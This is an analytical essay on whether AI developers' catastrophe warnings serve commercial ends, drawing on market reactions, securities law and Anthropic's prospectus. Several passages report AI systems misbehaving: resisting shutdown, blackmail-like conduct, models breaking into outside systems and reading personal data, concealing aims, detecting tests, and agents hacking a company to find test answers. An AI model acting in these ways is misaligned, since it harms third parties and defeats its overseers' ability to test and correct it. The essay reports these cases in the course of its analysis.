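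OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing on 8 June, a week after Anthropic, but Sam Altman told *Fortune* in September that going public then would be "ill-advised". That pushed the listing to 2027 at the earliest. OpenAI kept raising money privately. The Paypers reported a target valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money, while Peterson cites a Bloomberg report of about $1.4 trillion.

By autumn, sales were setting the two companies apart. OpenAI told investors in October that it expected run-rate revenue of $70 billion by year-end. According to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported in early December that the figure was still around $50 billion at the end of November, almost 20% below OpenAI's internal target. Nvidia and two other chipmakers fell about 8% on 4 December, while Anthropic's shares rose 4.1%. The two companies' warnings would have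 given investors no reason to expect that difference.

### What happened to other companies' shares

Anthropic had no traded shares until November, so the effect of its earlier announcements is easier to look for in the share prices of companies that were already trading. Cybersecurity firms are the obvious place to start, because a model that finds software flaws could draw customers away from them or bring them new ones.

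| Date in 2026 | News | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks | Zscaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic had launched a code scanner the previous Friday | Nearly −10% | −3% | Nearly −10% |
| 27 March | A leak revealed Mythos | −7% | −6% | −6% by late morning |
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Mythos and its launch partners | +6.2% | Nearly +5% | No figure |
| 9 April | Investors reconsidered Mythos | −7.5% | −3.9% | −11.4% |

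The February fall is the most revealing because it happened without Anthropic calling its product a danger to the world. B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026) describes an experimental tool that identified flaws and suggested repairs, which Anthropic offered to a limited group as a research preview. CrowdStrike lost nearly a tenth of its value in a day, apparently because investors were worried about a competitor.

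*CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that these cybersecurity stocks fell after the leak in March. The investment bank Stephens, cited in the same article, offered another reading of the news, that models like Mythos might increase threats instead of reducing the need for security. Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk* attributes the gains on 7 April to Anthropic naming CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks as partners. Two days later, CrowdStrike's shares fell by slightly more than they had gained.

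CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* described the 9 April fall in cybersecurity stocks as surprising because some of the companies were Anthropic's partners. The wider market rose that day, so a general slump can't explain the fall. Software companies also fell, including Snowflake by 11.8% and ServiceNow by 7.9%. Partnership offered little protection, since CrowdStrike, a launch partner, fell further than its rival SentinelOne, which was not.

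Mythos first looked like a threat to the security industry, but by June it looked like a reason to buy the industry's shares. A Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that CrowdStrike had risen 64% in May and Palo Alto Networks 57%, the best month on record for both. A fund that tracks the cybersecurity industry was up 23% for the year, while one that tracks software was down 1.3%. Jordan Klein of Mizuho Securities said that people had realised Mythos "actually could create more demand for security". A company's own results could still outweigh either view of Mythos. Zscaler fell 32% in a day in late May after a disappointing sales forecast.

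Single-day moves like these are weak evidence, because journalists look for a cause after the price has changed. Economists try to get better evidence from event studies. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, use that to calculate its expected return around an announcement, and treat any difference from the actual return as the effect of the news. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) did this for 29 releases of leading AI models and found that shares in the companies most exposed to AI outperformed those in the least exposed in the days around the releases. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) sets out a similar test of whether a company's share price response to news about what AI agents can do depends on how much the agents could affect its sales or costs.

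Both papers study reactions to what AI can do, and neither separates a danger claim from the capability news that usually accompanies it, which is the comparison needed here. Timing also makes it hard to link price moves to a particular release. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, yet prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, so a study of the release day alone would have missed most of the reaction. When another Chinese model, Kimi K3, appeared in July 2026, investors responded almost at once, but companies were also reporting earnings, chip shares were already being repriced and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again.

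A better test would compare how AI companies' shares moved after warnings that came with no new product, such as the 2023 extinction statement or Amodei's January essay, and after product launches that came with no warning. If warnings of danger raise share prices, the shares should rise after the warnings too. Few dates are suitable, and until Anthropic listed, the developers whose warnings matter most were all private or part of much larger companies.

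### Premium or discount

Phillips, Marcus and The New Republic all suggest that danger raises the price of an AI company. Michael Burry, the investor whose bet against American mortgages was the subject of *The Big Short*, may seem to support this view. At the end of May he said that neither Anthropic nor Elon Musk's SpaceX was worth even $1 trillion, according to NDTV. About two weeks earlier, he had complained that investors were following AI narratives and momentum without understanding the businesses they owned, according to *Michael Burry Warns SaaS Firms Are Downplaying AI Revenue Risks* (Jain, 2026).

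Frightening stories could be among those narratives, but Burry gave other reasons. Shopifreaks (2026) quotes him as calling the business of building models "far too expensive, too much brute force", and reports that he expected computing power to become a cheap commodity and considered current demand a "false signal". None of these objections depends on warnings of extinction, so even if AI companies are overpriced, their danger claims may not be the reason.

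Others regard danger as a problem for the seller. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September with a warning that the leading laboratories were gambling with people's lives. In *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), Semafor imagined lawyers trying to put that warning in a prospectus. In one mock risk factor, the company tells investors to value it by its "terminal value", a normal accounting term, and then reconsiders the word "terminal".

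Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year. If that annual risk continued indefinitely, and shareholders got nothing once everyone was killed, Anthropic would be worth about 15% less in Peterson's main calculation, with the same revenue and margins. That would have taken roughly $140 billion off the May valuation, less than the increase between the April offers and the May round.

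An investor might also discount a company for how it says it will respond to danger. Anthropic told prospective shareholders not to see their investment in "purely transactional terms", and its structure gives them almost no say in its decisions, so they could do little if it gave up profits for safety. If investors do apply this discount, a sincere warning should lower the price more than an insincere one, because a company that believes its warning is more likely to act on it.

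Investors had one chance to price a safety delay at the end of November, when Amodei said that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve safety and security. On 30 November, MarketBeat's automated alert *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* listed the delay as negative news in its explanation of the rise. It also mentioned a forecast of higher revenue and a decision by the index company MSCI to include Anthropic in an index, which would oblige some funds to buy the shares. At a 15% yearly return, a six-week delay should cost shareholders less than 2%, unless a rival uses the time to take Anthropic's customers.

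## What companies say about catastrophe when investors can sue

People who buy shares can sue over what a prospectus leaves out, but hardly anyone can sue Dario Amodei for getting the danger wrong when he warns in an interview that AI might escape human control. In September, The State of AI observed that existential risk had for years been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss and had helped set the company apart from competitors. Its officers and directors would now have to sign a document on the subject.

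### What the law rewards

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. If that filing includes a false statement that matters to investors, or omits a fact needed to stop it from misleading them, buyers can sue the company, its directors, everyone who signed it and the banks that sold the shares. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly, but the company cannot.

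Buyers can claim what they paid for their shares, capped at the offering price, minus what the shares are later worth. If Anthropic's shares fell 10% below their $83 offering price because investors learned of a danger the prospectus had left out, the buyers of all 980 million shares could together claim up to $8.1 billion. Adding a paragraph about the danger costs almost nothing, so lawyers have good reason to include one.

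Overstating a danger carries much less legal risk than understating it. An investor who read that the models were dangerous, bought the shares anyway and lost money will struggle to argue that the warning made her pay too much. She would have a better case if the company had invented the danger and she had paid more because it implied that the models were capable.

In 1995 Congress gave companies some protection for forward-looking statements, such as sales forecasts, if they add meaningful warnings. That protection does not cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic had to rely on an older, judge-made principle that a forecast is not misleading if it comes with specific warnings. This principle encourages companies to tailor warnings to their business, but it does not protect false statements about past events.

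A company therefore risks being sued if it warns that something may happen when it already has, such as hackers stealing its customers' data. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, under a related fraud law. Alphabet had warned of possible privacy failures without mentioning one it had already found.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), however, asks companies to keep risk factors concise and discourages generic ones. It also requires a short summary if the risk factor section runs past 15 pages. Anthropic's section is about six times that long.

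### Ninety-three pages of risk

Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. It must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The cover also carries a standard notice that the SEC has not vouched for the document's accuracy.

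Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Xataka's *El folleto para salir a bolsa de Anthropic incluye 94 páginas* puts the figure at 94 pages and compares the filing with those of other technology companies.

| Company | Pages of risk factors | Share of the filing |
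|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 94 | 23% |
| Uber | 48 | 13% |
| Spotify | 42 | 17% |
| SpaceX | 38 | 10% |

The percentages depend on which pages are counted as part of the filing. Ninety-three pages out of 335 is 28%, so Xataka must have used a higher page total for Anthropic, perhaps by including the accounts at the back. On either count, Anthropic devoted far more space to risk than the others did.

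The length of the risk section is weak evidence of how dangerous the technology is, because many of the pages concern ordinary matters such as the supply of computing power, local opposition to data centres and dependence on a few large customers. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* counts 88 risk factors in the November version, about one per page.

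Anthropic writes in its SEC filing that "concerns have been raised" by people inside the company, researchers, regulators and others in the industry. They fear that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse it, copy it, turn it into a weapon or let it act with great autonomy. The passage made headlines, and ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it at length. It contains no estimate of how likely this is. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes a similar sentence that refers to risks to "society" instead of "humanity".

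Anthropic warns more specifically that its own models could "resist shutdown" or use something like blackmail to stay switched on. It also describes tests in which a mistake left four models connected to the internet. Xataka reports that the models entered outsiders' real systems without permission, in sessions of up to 34 hours. One of them found a password, made itself an administrator and read somebody's personal data.

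Other passages concern the company's ability to notice such behaviour. Nolan reports that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims. Anthropic concedes that it may therefore become worse at measuring alignment, or how well a model's aims match what its developers intended. Its models also do a growing share of its research, "including our safety research". A misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in later models.

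Elsewhere in the November version, Anthropic presents its reliance on Claude as a strength. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. An investor could reasonably take the 90% as a sign of efficiency or as a measure of how much damage a misaligned model could do.

Most of this was already in a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September. The draft warned of existential risk, resistance to shutdown and conduct "resembling blackmail", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic also admitted in the draft that models may detect when they are being tested, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

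About 80 of the draft's 261 pages covered risk factors, while 48 covered the business. By October the risk section had grown by about 13 pages, but its share of the document had fallen from roughly 31% to 28%. Regulators may have asked for some of the additions. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that during the confidential review, SEC staff often ask companies to expand their discussion of risks, and that Anthropic amended its filing five times before making it public. New incidents or more cautious lawyers could equally explain the extra pages.

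### Alarming or understated?

Nolan called these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever made by a company going public. Reuters, as cited by Hindustan Times, found that few if any companies had ever suggested that their product could lead to human extinction. These judgements are fair when the disclosures are compared with other prospectuses.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, came to the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* after comparing the filing with what Anthropic's own people usually say. He complained that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats misaligned models as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot" because it wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

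The public record supports him on extinction. The phrase "concerns have been raised" is mild compared with what Anthropic's Evan Hubinger and Dario Amodei have said. Hubinger, the head of alignment science, wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. He also warned in September that an AI system might be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

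Securities law restricts publicity that might increase demand for shares before a listing. Anthropic cited those rules when it declined to answer the Los Angeles Times' questions in October. The rules evidently did not stop its leaders from discussing AI in general, since Amodei and Hubinger made their September remarks more than three months after the company filed confidentially.

Anthropic was franker with investors than it had been with Congress, though, about what its models had already done. In a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, the company blamed "the misconfiguration" of its tests rather than misaligned goals. It later backed away from that explanation, according to a list of grievances by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic opens the first risk factor in the November prospectus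 by admitting that its models "have in the past behaved" in unintended, misaligned or autonomous ways, including by taking harmful actions that nobody had directed.

The company did use softer wording in places. The summary of risk factors in the October filing contains the phrase "may behave", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The summary and the full risk factor are different passages, so the difference in wording doesn't show that Anthropic changed its position between October and November. But someone who read only the summary would have thought the misbehaviour was still hypothetical.

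Liability helps explain why the filing describes past events bluntly but is vague about extinction. A shareholder can prove that a break-in happened before the offering and that the company knew about it, but nobody can prove that the true chance of extinction was 15% when the prospectus implied less.

Someone injured by a model might also sue, and could quote an admission that its maker believed it might kill people. A company that writes "concerns have been raised" warns investors of the danger but gives an injured plaintiff little to use. Anthropic's lawyers may have chosen the phrase for this reason, although many prospectuses contain similar sentences.

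Risk factors exist to tell buyers how they might lose money, so Anthropic follows even its gravest warnings with their effect on the company. After writing that AI might progress beyond the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models, it adds that this could harm its business. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research similarly thinks the more immediate issue for investors is what "model misbehavior" means for whether Anthropic can keep growing.

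Mowshowitz also accused Anthropic of understating how much it would give up for safety. He reads the filing as committing the company to accept outside evaluators, but not to slow down unless the whole industry does. Amodei's September essay had likewise called on the industry as a whole, so the two documents are fairly close on this point. But the training delay Amodei announced in November went further than the prospectus had led investors to expect. A company has good reason to promise too little in a prospectus, since buyers can hold it to what the document says.

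The September draft also lacked a figure for safety spending. Anthropic called the work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear. Yet that month it had disclosed elsewhere that safety took up about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. Including the 6% figure would have reassured investors who feared that safety work would reduce profits, but worried those who feared an accident.

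Frank warnings can also help sales. Xataka points out that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, many customers choose the company for its reputation for safety, so each warning also serves as advertising to a bank deciding between Anthropic and OpenAI. This would explain why Anthropic was willing to publish the warnings, but it doesn't make them less accurate.

### A threshold met in advance

The danger Anthropic describes in most detail, models helping to build their successors, is also central to its business. Mowshowitz calls this the core of the plan and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* notes that the company also considers more capable AI necessary for making AI safe. A statement about the pace of AI-assisted AI development can therefore be both a warning and a sales forecast.

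*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how one paragraph on the subject changed over three filings. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration in its progress until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that it had previously failed to identify one in time. The Alphabet ruling encourages this kind of correction, in which a company discloses that a risk it had called possible has already occurred.

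The 2 November version also contained a warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold concerns AI-driven research that makes models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in two. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to meet it. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for much of the speed-up, and the trend must look likely to lead to even faster progress.

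On 10 November Anthropic announced in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. One day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the card assessed one model and the amendment concerned the direction of the company's research.

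Counting expectations of faster progress makes sense for safety, because the research behind that progress is already finished by the time test scores reveal it, and a company that waits for proof will act too late. But the amendment also suited the share sale. Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share on the same day, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), so investors deciding whether to buy were also being told that the company's products would probably improve much faster.

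Investors could not check the determination in Anthropic's announcement. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and that it kept some of its forecasts out of the public version of an assessment by the outside evaluator METR. The announcement resembles cheap talk in that investors cannot verify it, but Anthropic could be sued over it. Under *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A buyer of the shares who later concluded that Anthropic had no serious forecasts behind its determination could sue on those grounds.

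Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its safety policy page, so the news seems to have reached the public through a document written for investors. Securities law is probably part of the reason. Anthropic had already written that it might soon meet the threshold, and leaving that sentence unchanged after deciding it had met the threshold would have misled investors.

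### Liability outside the prospectus

Companies that don't sell shares to the public can also face legal action for exaggerating what their AI can do. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the SEC a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. They said he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand and the true rate of automation was effectively zero.

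Both cases depended on facts about an existing product. The same would be true if a developer falsely told investors that its withheld model could break into banks, and describing that ability as a danger should not protect the developer. Prosecutors would have no comparable facts to examine if a company forecast that some future system might end civilisation.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. The ban covers interviews and blog posts as well as formal reports, and it applies to both exaggeration and false reassurance.

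But the law's scope is narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs falls outside this definition. The 2023 statement on extinction probably does too, because it named no company's models. The law also excuses statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

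Only the state's attorney general can enforce the rule, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1 million every 12 minutes. If the state found that the company had lied about safety, losing customers would probably cost it far more than the fine.

A greater worry for developers that warn loudly is that opponents will use those warnings against them. On 12 November, six days before Anthropic priced its shares, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *Claims Journal* reported that the plaintiffs want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and that they cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

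The plaintiffs have a difficult case. Under the state's main law of this kind, private parties must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard when the catastrophe has not happened. The companies can also reply that their leaders were talking about future systems and hedged their claims. Even so, the warnings help the plaintiffs argue that the companies knew of the danger and carried on. Meta's leaders, who did not sign the 2023 statement, have probably made fewer statements that plaintiffs can quote.

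## Who warns, who reassures, and what that shows about motive

When an executive says in public that AI could kill everyone, opposing lawyers can quote the statement. Critics think executives keep saying it because their companies profit from it.

### The charge

Investors who hear that a product could overpower governments may conclude that it is very good. Frightened legislators may write rules that a company with billions in revenue can easily afford to follow but a start-up cannot. The people who described the danger also start to look like the only ones fit to manage it. Quartz read Dario Amodei's January essay partly as a pitch for Anthropic as the one company "worrying out loud".

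Economists use the term regulatory capture for rules that end up serving the companies they were meant to restrain. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has made this accusation for more than a year. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as saying in May 2025 that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about" but had been hyped far beyond the evidence. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in October 2025 he accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks wants fewer rules because he thinks regulation would slow American companies and let China win.

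Others make a similar charge for different reasons. Yann LeCun, who used to run AI research at Meta, is mainly defending open models, which anyone can download and strict rules might outlaw. Emily Bender thinks talk of extinction credits the software with powers it lacks, and she also complains that present harms are neglected.

Writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies point to future harm so that discrimination and deepfakes seem minor. He contrasts this with tobacco companies, which agreed in 1953 to fight regulation by asking for more research into whether smoking was harmful. He also notes that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023 and pushed to water down much of the EU's AI Act a few months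 later.

Sacks thinks the warnings produce too much regulation and AlgorithmWatch thinks they produce too little, so they can't both be right about the same law. The AI Act doesn't fit either account neatly. It gained duties for the most capable general models that the Commission's original proposal lacked, so alarm may have added some rules as well as weakening others. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the investment boom. Its simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the worry followed.

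### Why a company might prefer calm

In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to meet him and tried to get him to tone down his warnings about AI. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by pushing into AI. Fear of regulation is probably the most common reason for playing down the danger.

The risk of lawsuits gives AI companies a reason not to warn of catastrophe, and so does the risk of losing customers. A bank that reads that a model might conceal its aims has a reason not to give it access to accounts.

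The effect on staff is harder to predict. Axios' *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. A company in that position might want to calm its engineers, but AI researchers who can choose between employers may prefer one that admits the problem. Amodei has written that many people joined Anthropic because of its safety practices, and that he asks new recruits to say so to the companies they turned down.

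So the charge needs more than a benefit from warning. The benefit has to exceed what the same company would gain by sounding relaxed.

### Which companies warn

In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely collected what the heads of the biggest technology companies had said about AI causing human extinction. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and most had profited hugely from the AI boom. If warning of extinction were good for business, their leaders should have been doing it.

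Most leaders of the largest technology companies played down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, thought the fear was overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven, while his company's value rose about eightfold in two years. Musk was the only current leader of a company that size to say outright that AI threatened human existence.

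That is good evidence against the idea that fear is the best way to sell AI. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that warning may help only companies that need investors, because Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay for AI out of existing profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade outsiders to fund them. The French developer Mistral is a counterexample, since its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, raised large sums while dismissing talk of godlike AI.

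The situation Lovely described has also changed. In July 2026, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that AI-driven research might move too fast for humans to control. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* reported 1,293 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and, more surprisingly, Meta. By the end of November, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, was saying there was "no path forward without regulation".

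Warnings may have spread because they had become more profitable, or because the danger had become harder to deny. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents, while taking a test of hacking skill, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. An incident like that would worry engineers at Meta whether or not Meta stood to gain. But the 1,293 people who signed the letter did so as individuals, without committing their employers, and the letter asked governments to make slowing down possible without requiring any company to slow down.

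### Warnings and fundraising

Amodei published his best-known optimistic essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024, when Anthropic was seeking investment. In it he imagined the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Amazon invested another $4 billion the next month. This timing fits poorly with the theory that executives warn in order to raise money, because their warnings should then cluster around fundraising dates.

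The essay is evidence against the claim that fear attracts investors, but not against the claim that stories of enormous power attract them. An AI that could cure most diseases would be worth at least as much as one that could take over the world.

Events in June 2026 look worse for the companies. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, notes that within a fortnight both published warnings, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to list their shares. Anthropic called it plausible that AI would soon design its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement, and warned of losing control. OpenAI predicted recursive self-improvement by March 2028 and treated it as a goal, according to Daily Sabah. Gary Marcus told the newspaper that talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing", meant to address the public backlash against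 AI. On that reading, the companies were trying to reassure the public rather than using fear to promote a product.

Some coincidence was inevitable, because Anthropic spent so much of 2026 raising money. It closed funding rounds in February and May, filed confidentially in June, published its prospectus in October and listed in November. Between 1 January and 5 December, 58% of all days fell within 30 days of one of those events. Six prominent warnings from Amodei or the company can be set against them:

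| Warning in 2026 | Within 30 days of a financial event? |
|---|---|
| January: *The Adolescence of Technology* | Yes |
| April: Mythos announcement | No |
| June: paper on self-improving AI | Yes |
| July: *Pacing the Frontier* letter | No |
| September: essay calling for slower progress | No |
| November: second essay on the same subject | Yes |

Three of the six warnings fall within the window, slightly fewer than random dates would produce. Widening the window to 45 days adds the September essay, but the window then covers 79% of the year. Six warnings are too few to rule out a link, and someone else might choose a different six. Still, a warning's closeness to an Anthropic funding round is very weak evidence that the two are linked.

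Journalists have sometimes stretched the method further. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pairs Musk's support in September for slower progress with a $20 billion funding round that his company xAI had announced in January.

### What the speakers gave up

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic in September after four months there, accusing it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic employees have to stay six months before any of their shares become theirs, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He still had OpenAI shares, but he had accused OpenAI too, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*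 reports that he was leaving the industry.

Other people have made personal sacrifices, or expected to. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he thought this would cost him shares worth millions of dollars. OpenAI later dropped the condition, but the loss he expected when he refused is what matters for judging his sincerity. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken".

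These departures are strong evidence about the motives of the people who left, but weaker evidence about their bosses, since no chief executive has resigned over the danger. However, Coxon said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone, and he was in a position to know. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that two senior colleagues who stayed, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him. It is hard to see how their agreement helped Anthropic two months before its listing.

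Companies can make sacrifices as well. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei answered Nathan Calvin's list of grievances with a list of what Anthropic had given up. He wrote that Anthropic's biology safeguards block so many harmless questions that competitors use them as a selling point against Claude. The company also refuses to sell to firms controlled from China. It had models as capable as Mythos in February but held them back from the public until June. He thought the delay had used up much of a lead of several months.

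Some of these sacrifices turned out to be good for business. Amodei counts the Pentagon dispute as a sacrifice, and Anthropic did lose government work. But *Anthropic's Poorly Timed Truth-Telling* (Newcomer, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a million people a day were signing up for Claude in the first week of March, and attributes the surge to people rallying around a company that had stood up to Donald Trump. Anthropic could hardly have counted on that when it refused the Pentagon's terms, so the refusal may still have been a real gamble.

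OpenAI's clearest sacrifice was to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision in September. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI lost sales by holding the model back while it was trying to catch up with Anthropic.

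But a company unconcerned about extinction might have shelved the model too, because few customers want software that lies to them and exceeds its permissions. Sacks made this point two weeks earlier, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the market already punishes unpredictable models, so trading some power for reliability is "simply good business". OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the delay was short.

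A company's spending is a steadier measure of its motives than any single decision. The 6% of research computing that Anthropic devoted to safety in one week of July looks small for a company whose chief executive puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. But the figure is hard to interpret, because some safety research depends more on skilled researchers than on computing power, and because work that makes a model follow instructions can count as safety or as product development. A promised percentage is weak evidence unless outsiders can check it. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. It disbanded the team the following year, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received its share.

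### People with nothing to sell

The idea that machines might take over is much older than the AI companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic did not have to invent it to sell chatbots. Alan Turing raised it in a 1951 lecture, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about superhuman AI well before Google DeepMind, the oldest of the frontier developers, began in 2010.

Many people who own no stock in these companies share their concern. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called in September for "cast-iron guarantees" about the safety of AI, according to Fortune (2026). In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier developers, advice that would hurt the companies if many followed it.

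Outsiders' agreement with a warning is weaker evidence if they all rely on the same sources. An official who reads Anthropic's report on a dangerous model and repeats it adds no independent evidence. Yoshua Bengio can judge the research for himself, but even he can't examine most unreleased models.

People with no stake in AI companies also disagree. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* that people can keep control of AI without drastic measures, and that measures designed for superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be more like electricity. They were turning the argument into a book, so sceptics can have a commercial interest too. All this helps in judging whether the warnings are reasonable, but not much in judging why Amodei or Altman gives them, since an executive can repeat a reasonable warning for a bad reason.

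### Sam Altman, 2015 to 2026

Altman has been making public statements about the danger for longer than OpenAI has existed, and they have changed direction more than once.

| Date | What Altman said | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | He ran the start-up investor Y Combinator; OpenAI was ten months away |
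| May 2023 | AI could "go quite wrong"; he signed the extinction statement | ChatGPT was six months old and Congress was discussing rules |
| November 2023 | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | OpenAI was selling to businesses; its board was about to dismiss him briefly |
| September 2024 | An essay whose only specific downside was disruption to jobs | OpenAI was about to raise $6.6 billion and was fighting a California safety bill |
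| May 2025 | Making companies get approval before releasing models would be "disastrous" | The new Trump administration opposed AI regulation |
| April 2026 | Anthropic was using "fear-based marketing" | A rival's withheld model was in the news |
| September 2026 | "We need to pace the frontier" | OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face; he was putting off its listing |
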